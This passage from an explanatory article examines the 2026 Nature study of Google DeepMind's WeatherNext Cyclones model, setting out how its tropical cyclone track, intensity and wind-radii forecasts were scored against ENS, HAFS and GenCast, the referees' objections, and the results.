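# How much more accurately Google DeepMind's WeatherNext forecast tropical cyclones than physics-based models in the 2026 Nature study

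## Tropical cyclone forecasts and the models the study compared

WeatherNext Cyclones is an AI model from Google DeepMind that forecasts tropical cyclones, the rotating storms known as hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific. Its main published test is *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, 6 August 2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's position, strength and size were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of leading earlier models. In its announcement of the paper, *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind equated that gain with roughly a decade of progress in meteorology.

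Most of the paper's 32 authors work at Google DeepMind and Google Research. Others come from the Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere, an American research institute. Four work at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the North Atlantic and East Pacific, and two at the UK Met Office. Both agencies would use the model, and NHC forecasters were already using it in 2025. The NHC also compiles part of the storm record used to score the forecasts. Concern about bias is eased by the fact that the NHC is part of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, whose own hurricane model was less accurate than WeatherNext in the study.

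### What a cyclone forecast has to predict

The track is the path of the storm's centre, which a forecast gives as a latitude and longitude at set times ahead. Intensity is the maximum sustained wind speed, usually in knots (1 knot is 1.85 km/h). US agencies calculate sustained wind by averaging over one minute and some others average over ten, so one storm can have two official intensities. Alet and colleagues used the US one-minute figures for every ocean.

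Wind radii measure a cyclone's size, which matters because two hurricanes with the same track and peak wind can hit very different lengths of coast. The radii are the distances from the centre that winds of at least 34, 50 and 64 knots reach. Cyclones are rarely symmetrical, so each quarter of the storm (north-east, south-east and so on) has its own radius for each wind speed, giving up to twelve numbers at each forecast time. A storm becomes a tropical storm at 34 knots and a hurricane at 64. One that peaks at 45 knots has only 34-knot radii.

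Nobody can continuously measure a storm's position, strength and size over open ocean. After a storm has passed, forecasters review the observations and agree on a best track, which is an estimate of all three, normally at six-hour intervals. An international archive, IBTrACS, gathers best tracks from agencies around the world, and Alet and colleagues used it both to train their model and to score it. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee asked how uncertain the archive's intensities and wind radii were. The authors pointed to the archive's documentation and the agencies' quality control.

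### Why physics-based models split the work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells. It starts with an analysis, which is the best estimate of the current weather and combines observations with a recent forecast. It then solves the equations of motion and heat for every cell in short time steps, usually on a supercomputer.

Large-scale winds steer a cyclone. They stretch across oceans, so forecasting a track several days ahead requires a model that covers much of the globe, but its grid can be fairly coarse. Strength is harder to forecast because it depends on the exchange of heat and moisture near the storm's core, where wind and pressure change sharply over a few kilometres. *Moving Nest Features for HAFS* (Ramstrom, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the grid spacing needed there at 1 to 4 km and adds that a global model cannot run at that spacing in the time forecasters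 have. The US global model, GFS, had a spacing of 13 km. Going from 9 km to 2 km multiplies the number of grid columns by about twenty, and a finer grid also needs shorter time steps.

Forecasters also use that computing power to run the same forecast many times. The resulting set of forecasts, called an ensemble, shows the range of possible outcomes for a storm. The average of its members, the ensemble mean, also serves as a single forecast, and it tends to have smaller errors than any one member because the members' random errors partly cancel. The paper's first draft described a trade-off between large-scale circulation and fine-scale processes. A referee objected that a forecast needs both, and that modellers instead give up ensemble size to get higher resolution. The authors agreed and revised the introduction to describe a trade-off between high resolution and both the area covered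 and the number of members.

An upgrade at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) provides good evidence that the grid matters this much, at least for physics-based models. On 27 June 2023, ECMWF refined the grid of its global ensemble, ENS, from 18 km to 9 km. *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell, 2023) reported that errors in cyclones' central pressure, a close proxy for strength, fell by around 20%, and position errors by up to 10%. ECMWF's separate single forecast, HRES, also got the new software but already had a 9 km grid, and its cyclone scores hardly changed. This suggests that the finer grid was the main cause of the improvement, which was greater for strength than for track.

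Even with 9 km grid spacing, though, a global model is too coarse to represent a storm's core accurately. NHC forecasters typically disregard the ECMWF and GFS models when forecasting intensity, according to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?*, although both are among the best at predicting a storm's track. For intensity, forecasters have relied on regional models, which cover a limited area and use a very fine grid around the storm.

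Regional models also forecast tracks, and a referee asked why they would do so less accurately than global models when they cover both the surrounding flow and the storm's core. Part of the reason is probably that a regional model has to take the weather at its edges from a global model, including any errors.

### The rival models

Alet and colleagues chose one strong model of each kind for the main comparison: the global model ENS, the regional model HAFS (version A), from NOAA, and the AI model GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind system. They put the other models in the paper's supplement. Most of the grid spacings and member counts below come from the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026).

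| Model | Kind | Grid spacing | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | Global, physics-based | 9 km (18 km until 27 June 2023) | 50 |
| HRES | Global, physics-based | 9 km | 1 |
| GEFS | Global, physics-based | 25 km | 31 |
| HAFS, version A | Regional, physics-based | 6 km, with a 2 km nest (later 5.4 and 1.8 km) | 1 |
| HAFS, version B | Regional, physics-based | 6 km, with a 2 km nest | 1 |
| HWRF | Regional, physics-based | 13.5 km, with nests of 4.5 and 1.5 km | 1 |
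| HMON | Regional, physics-based | 18 km, with nests of 6 and 2 km | 1 |
| GenCast | Global, AI | 28 km | 50 |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | Global, AI | 28 km | 50 or 1,000 |

ENS forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its members differ because ECMWF starts them from slightly different versions of the current weather and makes small random changes to the physics as they run. The 2023 upgrade fell inside the study's test period, so WeatherNext may have been compared with a weaker version of ENS for part of that time. The effect is small for the Atlantic and East Pacific, where almost all the test cases came after the upgrade, compared with about three quarters worldwide.

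HRES is a single forecast that starts from the unaltered analysis. Since the upgrade, it has been equivalent to the ensemble's unaltered member, the control, apart from small technical differences, as ECMWF explained in *Plans for high-resolution forecast (HRES) and ensemble forecast (ENS) control run*. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF (2026) announced that it had removed the duplication, so the name HRES now refers to older forecasts. GEFS is the American global ensemble. ENS was the right choice for the main test of track forecasts because, in the supplement, it had slightly smaller errors than GEFS at every lead time (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes) and smaller errors than HRES from three and a half days onward.

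HAFS went into service on the same day as the ENS upgrade. Each run produces a single forecast, about five days long. The outer grid, with 6 km spacing in the version described, covers a region roughly 75 degrees across. The 2 km nest inside it is about 12 degrees, or 1,300 km, wide. During the run, the software locates the storm's centre from nine fields, including sea-level pressure and winds at several heights, and moves the nest with it.

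NOAA planned to give version A a slightly finer grid from mid-July 2024, according to Zhang's *Review of NOAA's Operational Hurricane Prediction Systems and HAFS* (2024). The NHC now lists the finer grid spacing, so for most of the 2024 hurricane season forecasters probably used a model with a slightly finer grid than the one described in the Nature study.

The authors scored HAFS only in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, and told a referee that this was where NOAA runs it. According to Zhang, however, version A runs on request for storms in every ocean basin (the regions into which forecasters group cyclones). The restriction therefore reflects the scope of the study more than any limit of HAFS. As a result, the main test doesn't compare WeatherNext Cyclones with a high-resolution regional model for typhoons in the western Pacific.

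HWRF and HMON are the older models that HAFS was meant to replace. HWRF started in 2007 with an inner grid spacing of 9 km, which was reduced to 1.5 km worldwide in 2018. The study uses HWRF to measure past progress in intensity forecasting because of this long history. NOAA had planned to retire both models at the end of November 2024, but the NHC still listed them in June 2026.

Zhang reported that HAFS was about 15% better than HWRF on intensity beyond the second day in the 2023 season. For 2024, however, PreventionWeb named HMON and HWRF as the top physics-based models for intensity, ahead of both versions of HAFS. A single season is evidently too short to settle which regional model is best, so HAFS may not have been the strongest model to compare against. The supplement mostly resolves this doubt. Over 2023 and 2024 together, HMON and both versions of HAFS had similar intensity errors,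 and WeatherNext Cyclones had smaller errors than all four regional models at almost every lead time.

GenCast, another model in the comparison, forecasts weather using patterns learned from decades of past analyses rather than by solving equations of motion. It produces a series of ordinary weather maps, and a separate tracking program then looks for storms in them. On a 28 km map, a hurricane's strongest winds blur into their surroundings, so a program that reads off the highest wind gets a figure that is far too low. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues found in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026) that this problem is common among AI weather models, which forecast tracks well but persistently underestimate strength.

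Alet and colleagues estimated GenCast's winds from the storm's central pressure, using a standard formula that they tuned to fit. This considerably reduced GenCast's intensity error. One referee questioned whether they should modify a competing model at all. The team replied that the unmodified version would have been too easy to beat, and published results for both versions. GenCast does not forecast wind radii, so the study left it out of that comparison.

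### How WeatherNext Cyclones makes a forecast

WeatherNext Cyclones starts from two successive ECMWF analyses, six hours apart. It predicts the world's weather six hours later, together with the position, maximum wind and wind radii of any cyclone. It infers the storm's strength from the surrounding weather and does not simulate the core. It then uses its own weather prediction as input for the next six-hour step, taking sixty steps for a 15-day forecast. The ensemble members differ because they come from four separately trained copies of the network, each of which also takes in random numbers that vary the result. All members start from the same weather, whereas ECMWF alters it from one member to the next. One 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's TPU chips, and many chips can work in parallel, so the model can produce either 50 members, the same number as ENS, or 1,000.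 The model still depends on physics for its starting data, because ECMWF makes its analyses with a physics-based model. After a referee pressed the authors about this, they revised the paper to state explicitly that the AI takes over only once an analysis exists.

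## Which storms, basins and lead times were scored

Alet and colleagues tested WeatherNext Cyclones mainly on past storms. They started the model from the analysis for a given day and compared its forecast with what the storm did. The model could not have trained on the same storms for this test to work, so they trained a separate version for each test year, on data that ended the previous December. The version that forecast the storms of 2023, for example, had no data later than 2022. When a referee asked why they used separate versions, they answered that they wanted to copy real use, in which each new season's model can learn from the season before (*Peer Review File*). Nothing else about the training changed from year to year.

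Most of the training uses a long archive of analyses that ends in January 2018, and only the last stage uses the extra, more recent years.

Outsiders can check this separation because Google DeepMind has released the trained networks. *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a converted copy in three versions, with training data ending in 2022, 2023 or 2024. The first two versions correspond to the paper's results for 2023 and 2024, respectively, and the third ran live during the 2025 season. Anyone repeating the test on a particular storm can choose a version whose training data ends before that storm.

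### Why 2025 covers only two basins

The authors scored storms in every basin for 2023 and 2024, but only those in the North Atlantic and East Pacific for 2025. They added 2025 after the first round of review. No referee had asked for it, but the editor had stressed the model's operational use, and 2025 was the first season in which forecasters had live access to the model.

The best tracks for that year were still provisional. Outside the two basins the NHC covers, the archive did not yet have a final classification of each storm, such as tropical or extratropical, which the scoring rules require. The US figures for position, wind and size in those other basins were also unfinished and less reliable.

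The 2025 test also scores only the ensemble mean, leaving out the probability forecasts. The authors kept this test out of the main text and let the editor decide whether the abstract should say 2023–2024 or 2023–2025. The published abstract gives 2023–2025, while Google DeepMind describes a test on cyclones "from 2023 to 2024" in its announcement. Both date ranges are defensible, because the main results pool 2023 and 2024 to get a larger sample, and 2025 is an extra check on two basins.

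### Matched and unmatched scoring

For storms that already existed, the researchers followed the rules that the NHC uses to grade its own forecasts each year. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) describe those rules in *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season*, and both also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

The study scored a forecast only if the best track classed the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast started and at the time being forecast. This includes hurricanes, tropical storms and weaker systems called tropical depressions, as well as subtropical storms and depressions, which share some features with storms at higher latitudes. It excludes disturbances that have not yet become cyclones, the remnants of decayed cyclones, and extratropical cyclones, which draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air.

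If a hurricane moves north and turns extratropical four days after a forecast begins, the forecast's errors count only for the first three days, even if the storm goes on to hit Newfoundland or Ireland with damaging winds. The rule therefore leaves out some forecasts that matter to people. But the NHC was using it long before this study, so the authors had little freedom to choose flattering cases. When a referee asked why the sample included subtropical depressions, they replied that they were following the NHC's list.

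The comparison also has to be matched, so a case counts only if every model forecasts an active cyclone for that start time and lead time. Otherwise, a model that kept losing the most difficult storms could have a lower average error than one that continued to forecast them. In an ensemble, a storm may die out in some members and survive in others. The authors averaged only the members that still had the storm, and required at least 30% of all members to have it, or 15 in a 50-member ensemble.

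Matching also limits every comparison with HAFS to the North Atlantic and East Pacific. Evidence about typhoons or Indian Ocean cyclones therefore comes only from comparisons without HAFS, mainly those with ENS and GenCast.

Neither rule applies to the tests of strike probabilities, which are the chances that a storm or its strong winds will reach a particular place. For these, the study scored each model on all its own forecasts, without matching them to other models' forecasts, and included every stage of a storm's life. A model loses marks if it misses a storm or predicts one that never appears.

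### How far ahead the tests run

WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts 15 days ahead. One referee pointed out that the abstract made much of this, while the first draft had little evidence beyond day five. The authors replied that they had used the longest lead time that gave confident results in each kind of test:

| Test | Longest lead time | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Existing storms, matched | About 7 days | Few cyclones last longer |
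| Strike probabilities, unmatched | 10 days | Length of the cyclone tracks from ENS |
| General weather | 15 days | Length of the ENS forecast |

Forecast length also varies by model and start time. HAFS stops after about five and a half days, so the study's charts have a break there and continue without HAFS. ENS starts four times a day, but the tracks from its 06:00 and 18:00 UTC runs end at six and a quarter days. The strike-probability results for seven and ten days therefore use only the 00:00 and 12:00 UTC runs.

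The general weather test covers only 2023 and compares global forecasts of wind, temperature and pressure with ECMWF's analyses. It does not score cyclone forecasts. The study did not directly measure cyclone forecasts beyond day ten, though a model that predicts global weather well at 12 days may also be useful for cyclones at that range. The lack of longer-range cyclone scores matters less for official forecasts of position and strength, which the NHC issues only up to five days ahead.

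### How many forecasts were scored

Four matched comparisons in the supplement illustrate the sample sizes. The last row includes WeatherNext Cyclones Mini, a smaller version of the model with a coarser grid.

| Models compared with WeatherNext Cyclones | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAFS (A and B), HWRF, HMON | 718 | 530 | 390 | 292 | 216 | – | – |
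| ENS, GEFS, HRES | 720 | 534 | 390 | 148 | 103 | – | – |
| GenCast only (intensity) | 1,157 | 915 | 714 | 548 | 407 | 300 | 211 |
| Mini, GenCast, ENS, HAFS (track) | 654 | 491 | 362 | 264 | 188 | 291 | 198 |

The first two rows cover the North Atlantic and East Pacific in 2023 and 2024. Counts fall at longer lead times, mostly because some storms end sooner. A five-day forecast can be included only if the storm still exists five days later.

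In the comparison with other global models, however, the count drops from 390 to 148 between day three and day four, far more than the number of surviving storms would explain. HRES probably caused the drop, because for most of this period two of its four daily runs stopped short of four days. One model with short or missing forecasts can shrink a matched sample for every model. To guard against this, the NHC includes a model in its main comparison only if it was available at least two-thirds of the time, according to *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

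In the last row, the count instead rises from 188 on day five to 291 on day six. The HAFS forecasts had ended by then, so a case no longer needed one to qualify. The count falls steadily in the comparison with GenCast only, which never included HAFS.

Most of the cases added on day six probably come from outside the North Atlantic and East Pacific. In those two basins, samples with and without the regional models were almost identical over the first three days, so removing HAFS should add few cases there. If so, the results through day five and from day six onward cover different groups of storms, and a change in a model's error between those two days may reflect the storms more than the model.

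The counts also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Forecasts start every six hours, so a cyclone that lasts ten days can supply about 20 five-day forecasts, all made in much the same weather. Roughly ten such cyclones would be enough to supply the 216 cases on day five. The study allowed for this in its significance tests by resampling whole storms. The extra year adds less than it might seem to, because the NHC issued only 240 forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025, compared with 347 in 2024 and a long-term average of about 325.

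### Interpolated forecasts

A forecast is only useful if it arrives in time, and most of the models in the study do not finish before forecasters need them. The NHC's reports illustrate the problem with the cycle that begins at 12:00 and the American global model, GFS:

| Time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | Starting point of the previous GFS run |
| 12:00 | The new cycle begins, and forecasters estimate the storm's current position and strength |
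| 15:00 | The NHC publishes its official forecast |
| About 16:00 | The GFS run that starts from the 12:00 weather is ready, an hour too late |

Forecasters therefore take the 06:00 run, which they already have, and adjust it. Its six-hour forecast describes 12:00, so they can compare it with the storm's observed position and strength at that time. If the run put the storm 40 km too far west, they shift the forecast track east so that it starts at the observed position. They adjust the wind speed in a similar way. Hours 6 to 126 of the old run then become hours 0 to 120 of the new forecast. It is called an interpolated forecast because models once gave results only every 12 hours, and forecasters had to fill in the values between them before shifting the forecast.

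Alet and colleagues used interpolated forecasts for their main comparisons. WeatherNext Cyclones needs interpolation too, because it has to wait for ECMWF's analysis. They took its forecast from six hours earlier and corrected it with the storm reports that forecasters have in real time. For HAFS, they used the NHC's interpolated version. This makes the test much closer to the conditions forecasters work under than a comparison of raw model output would be, because forecasters can't use a forecast that arrives too late.

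The tests on past seasons did not perfectly imitate real conditions. The program that follows a storm through the AI's output needs the storm's starting position. In these tests, it took that position from the best track, which forecasters settle only after the event, whereas in live use it relies on real-time reports. This probably gave WeatherNext only a small advantage, because the neural network does not use the storm's recorded position as an input and the later correction used real-time reports.

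A larger departure from real conditions favoured ENS, which the study scored as if its 06:00 run were available to forecasters preparing the 12:00 cycle. This is the same six-hour delay assumed for WeatherNext. A forecast must arrive within six and a half hours of its starting time to be ready for the next cycle, and ENS takes longer, so forecasters preparing the 12:00 cycle actually use the ENS run from 00:00, which is twelve hours old.

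A forecast that starts six hours earlier generally has larger errors because it must predict six hours further ahead to reach the same moment. Correcting it to the storm's current position removes only some of that disadvantage, so WeatherNext's practical lead over ENS was probably a few hours greater than in the published figures. This does not apply to the comparison with HAFS.

### Objections to the scoring

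Referees raised several doubts about whether these rules were fair, and the authors' replies were not equally convincing.

A referee called it unfair to compare WeatherNext's ensemble mean with the single forecasts of HAFS and the other regional models, and asked for the errors of individual WeatherNext members or a consistent comparison of means with means. The authors acknowledge in the supplement that a mean has a systematic advantage in average error. They defend the comparison on the grounds that forecasters routinely use ensemble means and that the NHC grades them alongside single forecasts. Cangialosi and Martinez do this in their report on 2024, where they rank the GEFS mean among the individual models.

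The authors also told the referee that their supplement showed results for individual ensemble members. None of the 19 figures in the published supplement shows these results, so it is hard to tell how much of WeatherNext's gain over HAFS comes from averaging and how much from better forecasts.

For most of the test period, ECMWF's HRES was essentially a single run of its ensemble, ENS. The two had similar intensity errors, so averaging the ensemble's members had little effect. But global models tend to make storms too weak, and averaging cannot remove an error that all members share. Averaging might help more in a model without that bias.

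The objection that WeatherNext's ensemble mean was compared with a single HAFS forecast matters little to a forecaster. HAFS needs too much computing to run as a large ensemble, while WeatherNext can be run as one, so the sensible choice is whichever guidance has the smaller error. The objection matters more for the scientific claim that AI can predict a storm's strength better than a detailed simulation of its core, and a comparison of single forecasts would have been valuable there. It doesn't apply to the results for ENS, GEFS and GenCast, because those models were also scored on their ensemble means.

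Another referee worried about matched scoring because it excludes the storms a model misses. A model that forecast storms only when its confidence was high could miss many and still score well. The referee asked for each model's hit rate, the share of real storms that it forecast.

Matching offers some protection, because when a cautious model drops a difficult storm, that case is removed for every model and all are still scored on the same storms. But the remaining cases are those in which the cautious model had high confidence, which may favor it over the others, and the cases it missed don't count against it.

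The authors declined to add hit rates because, they said, a model that misses storms gets a worse score in the unmatched tests. They also argued that hit rates could be unfair to regional models, because NOAA may not run HAFS for every storm, and a storm for which nobody requested a forecast would count as a miss.

The unmatched tests are a good answer for ENS and GenCast, but they combine misses, false alarms and position errors in one score, so they do not show how often WeatherNext fails to forecast a storm at all. The argument about HAFS is reasonable, but it does not justify withholding hit rates for the global models, which forecast the whole world whether or not a storm is present. The strike-probability tests do not include HAFS, so the study does not measure how often WeatherNext misses storms that HAFS forecasts.

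The authors did not directly score the formation of new storms, or tropical cyclogenesis, either. Their first draft said that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis". A referee objected that experts disagree on when a disturbance becomes a cyclone, and asked for at least one test of the time and place of formation, preferably for each basin. The authors removed the claim instead of testing it. They argued that the strike-probability tests already cover formation indirectly, since a model must predict that a storm will form before it can predict the storm's winds. They added that records of when and where storms form are particularly unreliable.

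Forecasts of new cyclones can be scored despite that unreliability. The NHC publishes the chance that a disturbance will become a cyclone within two days and within seven, and checks those percentages against what happened after each season. For the Atlantic in 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day percentages were generally accurate, while the lower seven-day percentages were somewhat too low. The WeatherNext researchers could have compared their model with ENS in the same way. They told the referee that they expected it to do much better than ENS, which they described as too quick to predict new storms, but they published no separate test of this.

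## Track error

Track error is the distance between a storm's forecast position and its best-track position at the same time. Alet and colleagues measured it along a great circle, the shortest route over the Earth's surface. Degrees would be a misleading unit because a degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator but only about 96 km at 30° north.

An ensemble's track error is the distance from its members' mean storm position to the best track, provided at least 30% of members still predict the storm. The published error for each lead time is the average over all qualifying forecasts.

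Track error does not distinguish between a wrong path and wrong timing, although these are very different mistakes for a coastal town. If a storm is moving at 20 km/h, a forecast that has the right path but runs five hours late has a track error of 100 km, and so does a forecast that has the right timing but passes 100 km to one side.

### Why the mean can beat every member

In this invented example, an ensemble has three members. The table gives each member's position relative to the observed storm, over an area small enough to treat as flat.

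| Forecast | East or west of the storm | North or south of the storm | Track error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 100 km west | 0 km | 100 km |
| Member B | 60 km east | 80 km north | 100 km |
| Member C | 80 km east | 60 km south | 100 km |
| Mean position | 13 km east | 7 km north | 15 km |

Every member is 100 km off, but the mean is only 15 km off because the members' errors point in different directions. On a flat map, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the members' average squared distance from the mean. In square kilometres, that is 10,000 = 222 + 9,778, so almost all of the members' squared error is scatter, which averaging removes.

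Averaging would not remove an error shared by all members. If such an error also shifted the same three forecasts 150 km north, the mean would be 157 km out. Member C would be more accurate, with an error of 120 km.

Losing a member can also shift the mean considerably. If member A in the original example lost the storm, the error of the mean would rise from 15 km to 71 km. A mean of only a few remaining members is therefore less dependable, which is a good reason to require that a minimum share of members still track the storm.

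The mean can also fall where no member puts the storm. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, give the example of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, when the members of ENS split into separate clusters a few days ahead. A point between two clusters may be the safest single guess even though the storm is unlikely to go there. When a referee suggested illustrating the model with its ensemble mean, Alet and colleagues kept a single member in the figure because averaging produces a smoothed state that is not physically realistic. Track error measures how good a single best guess is, but a forecaster also needs to see the range of positions the members predict.

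### Results for 2023 and 2024

In the supplement's comparisons for the North Atlantic and East Pacific, WeatherNext Cyclones had a lower average track error than each of the three global and four regional physics-based models at every lead time up to five days.

Google DeepMind puts WeatherNext's three-day track error at around 100 km for 2023 to 2025, well below that of ENS. The supplement separately reports a 100 km reduction in error relative to ENS, for longer forecasts with errors of around 300 km.

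ENS was the strongest global rival overall, but it beat HRES only from three and a half days onward. Since HRES was essentially a single run of ENS for most of the period, comparing the two shows roughly how much averaging helps. In the first few days, the members of an ensemble have hardly separated, so averaging them makes little difference. Later they spread out, and the mean becomes more accurate than a single run. However, the sample also shrinks sharply between day three and day four, so some of the change may come from the different mix of storms. Averaging probably also accounts for some of WeatherNext's gain over HRES at four and five days.

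HAFS had the lowest track errors of the regional models, and version A did better than version B. Early in the revised paper, Alet and colleagues wrote that WeatherNext was significantly more accurate than HAFS on intensity and wind radii, but did not mention track. A referee took this to mean that HAFS was just as good on track. They explained that they had mentioned HAFS only for the measures on which it had previously been the best model, and that the most accurate track models were global ensembles.

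After discussions with NHC forecasters, they gave three reasons why HAFS trails the global models on track:

- Interactions between its nested grids can lose part of the global weather pattern that steers the storm.
- Its developers tuned some of the formulas for small-scale processes mainly to improve intensity.
- It produces a single forecast, so it has no members to average.

The third reason probably matters least in the first three days, because HRES is also a single forecast and ENS had an advantage over it only after that. The other two reasons are plausible, but the study did not test them separately.

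GenCast had smaller track errors than HAFS but larger ones than WeatherNext. Even WeatherNext Cyclones Mini, which uses a single network and a grid spacing of about 111 km, mostly had smaller track errors than GenCast, ENS and HAFS, so a fine grid is evidently not essential for forecasting a storm's path.

### Steering winds and general weather

In the tropics, the winds on the equatorward side of a large high-pressure system usually carry a storm westward. When the storm reaches the edge of the high, it turns towards the pole, and the westerly winds at higher latitudes then carry it east. A forecast that extends the high too far west will predict the turn too late, even if it represents the eye well.

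Small errors in these winds add up. A track error of 100 km after 72 hours corresponds to an average error of about 1.4 km/h in the storm's motion. A model that forecasts large-scale winds slightly better for several days should therefore forecast tracks noticeably better. Official track forecasts have improved at about the same pace as physics-based forecasts of large-scale weather patterns, which supports this.

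In the general weather test, WeatherNext forecast large-scale weather better than ENS. Alet and colleagues compared the two models throughout 2023 on wind, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces at eight levels of the atmosphere, along with temperature, wind and pressure near the surface. Each combination of variable, level and lead time counted as one target. WeatherNext scored significantly better than ENS on 99.2% of targets. The average improvement was 10.8%, and the largest was 27.6%. On the same targets, its average improvement over GenCast was 6.5%.

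These percentages refer to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole ensemble with the value in the analysis. At each point on the map, the score is the members' average distance from the analysed value minus half their average distance from one another. Lower scores are better. If two ensembles have the same average distance from the analysed value, the one with more tightly bunched members scores worse because its spread understated the uncertainty.

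The test favours WeatherNext in two ways. First, Google DeepMind trained the network to minimise this score, using the same kind of ECMWF analyses in the last stage, whereas ENS is a physical simulation that was not designed around one score. Second, almost half of 2023 came before the June upgrade to ENS, so the average margin over the current version may be smaller than 10.8%. Neither point is likely to change the overall result, because WeatherNext did better on nearly every variable and lead time.

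A model can score well on a global average and still forecast poorly near cyclones, because they occupy a tiny part of the map. Chalumeau and colleagues, who work mainly at the French research institute Inria and the insurer AXA, tested for this using storms in 2025. They evaluated GenCast and FGN, a version of the WeatherNext model trained on global weather without any storm records. Both had a larger percentage lead over ENS near cyclones than globally. Accuracy near cyclones matters more for track forecasts than the global score does, because the winds around a storm steer it.

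### Tracks from weather forecasts alone

If steering winds explain the result, a model trained only on global weather should also forecast tracks well. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compared FGN with GenCast on the weather of 2023, using 56 ensemble members for each. Neither model had trained on storm records, and a tracking program located the cyclones in their forecast maps. FGN's mean tracks were significantly more accurate. FGN is larger, with about 180 million parameters in each of its four networks compared with GenCast's 57 million, and it forecasts in six-hour steps instead of twelve-hour ones. Whichever of these differences mattered most, the tracks improved without any special training on cyclones.

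A referee had doubts about this kind of training because the score is calculated separately for each variable at each place, so a model could score well at every point and still produce weather maps whose parts do not fit together. That would be a serious fault in a track forecast, because a cyclone has to persist as a single moving system, with low pressure at its centre and warm air above it.

Alet and colleagues ran a conventional tracking program on the weather maps from WeatherNext Cyclones, ignoring the storm positions that the network also predicts. The track errors were close to those of the network's own positions. This is good evidence that the maps contain coherent storms moving along realistic paths, and that most of the track accuracy comes from the weather forecast. Training on storm records added only a small improvement, at lead times beyond five days.

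The outside test by Chalumeau and colleagues avoids averaging separate clusters of predicted positions. They made one forecast for each storm that reached hurricane strength, starting about 12 hours before its first recorded wind speed. They spread a smooth patch of probability around each ensemble member's position and added the patches together. They then checked how much probability the resulting map assigned to the storm's actual position.

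FGN had lower track errors than ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms of 2025 with enough data, and GenCast had lower errors than ENS for 78%. FGN beat GenCast on 61%. In an earlier test on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, an older version of GenCast beat ENS on 68% of storms, and Nvidia's AI weather model, FourCastNet 3, also beat ENS on 58%. The 2025 sample is small, but each storm counts only once, so a few long-lived cyclones cannot dominate the result.

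The same test gives some of the information on missed storms that the *Nature* study left out. Across the 53 storms considered for 2025, the tracking program found the real storm in an average of 79% of FGN's members and 66% of ENS's, so FGN's better positions evidently did not come from dropping difficult storms more often. The researchers could not tell whether the lower figure for ENS reflected a fault in its forecasts or the way the program detects storms, and they did not count false alarms.

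Track and intensity errors were nearly uncorrelated in WeatherNext's ensemble mean. In response to a referee, Alet and colleagues compared the two at one, three, five and seven days and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.10, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Chalumeau and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation among individual members of the models they tested. This is plausible, because a member that wrongly takes a storm over land will usually also make it too weak.

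## Intensity and wind-size error

Alet and colleagues scored intensity separately from position because a model can place a storm accurately and still get its strength badly wrong. Intensity error is the absolute difference, in knots, between a storm's forecast maximum wind and its best-track maximum wind at the same time. If the best-track wind is 100 knots, a forecast of either 90 or 110 knots has an error of 10 knots. The study reports the mean absolute error, the average of these differences, for each lead time.

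The score uses only the US one-minute winds. During training, the network also learned to predict a second wind speed, which the researchers calculated by converting reports from agencies in China, India, Réunion and Australia to the US scale.

### Error and bias

Mean absolute error measures how large the errors are, regardless of direction. Bias is the average error with the plus and minus signs kept, so it shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Errors in opposite directions cancel out. In this invented example, two models have the same mean absolute error but different biases. All figures are in knots.

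| Storm | Observed wind | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 90 |
| 4 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Mean absolute error | | 10 | 10 |
| Bias | | 0 | −10 |

Adding 10 knots to all of Model B's forecasts would make them perfect. No fixed adjustment would improve Model A, because any change that helps two of its forecasts makes the other two worse. A strongly biased model can therefore contain more useful information than its error suggests.

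*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested four early AI weather models on northern-hemisphere storms from May to November 2023, and reported error and bias separately. Three of the researchers later co-wrote the *Nature* paper. The AI models' track errors were comparable to those of the best models that forecasters were using, but their intensity errors were larger than those of even the simplest statistical forecasts, which use only a storm's recent behaviour and the typical behaviour of past storms. The AI models almost always weakened the storm, especially in the first 24 hours, so their intensity forecasts were far too low on average.

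Interpolation only partly solves this. It shifts the whole forecast to match the storm's latest observed strength, which removes a constant bias but not one that grows as the storm strengthens. Suppose a model shows 60 knots for a storm with winds of 100 knots. Interpolation adds 40 knots to the whole forecast. If the storm then strengthens to 130 knots while the model's version reaches only 70, the adjusted forecast is 110 knots, which is 20 too low.

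### Intensity results for 2023 and 2024

In the North Atlantic and East Pacific, WeatherNext Cyclones had a lower average intensity error than all the global and regional physics-based models at "almost all" lead times, according to the supplement. For track, it led at every lead time up to five days.

WeatherNext's lead over the global models is less impressive than its lead over the regional ones. Cangialosi and colleagues found that ECMWF's global model had little or no intensity skill in the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025 and none in the East Pacific in 2025. The NHC measures skill as the percentage by which a model's error is smaller than that of a simple statistical forecast.

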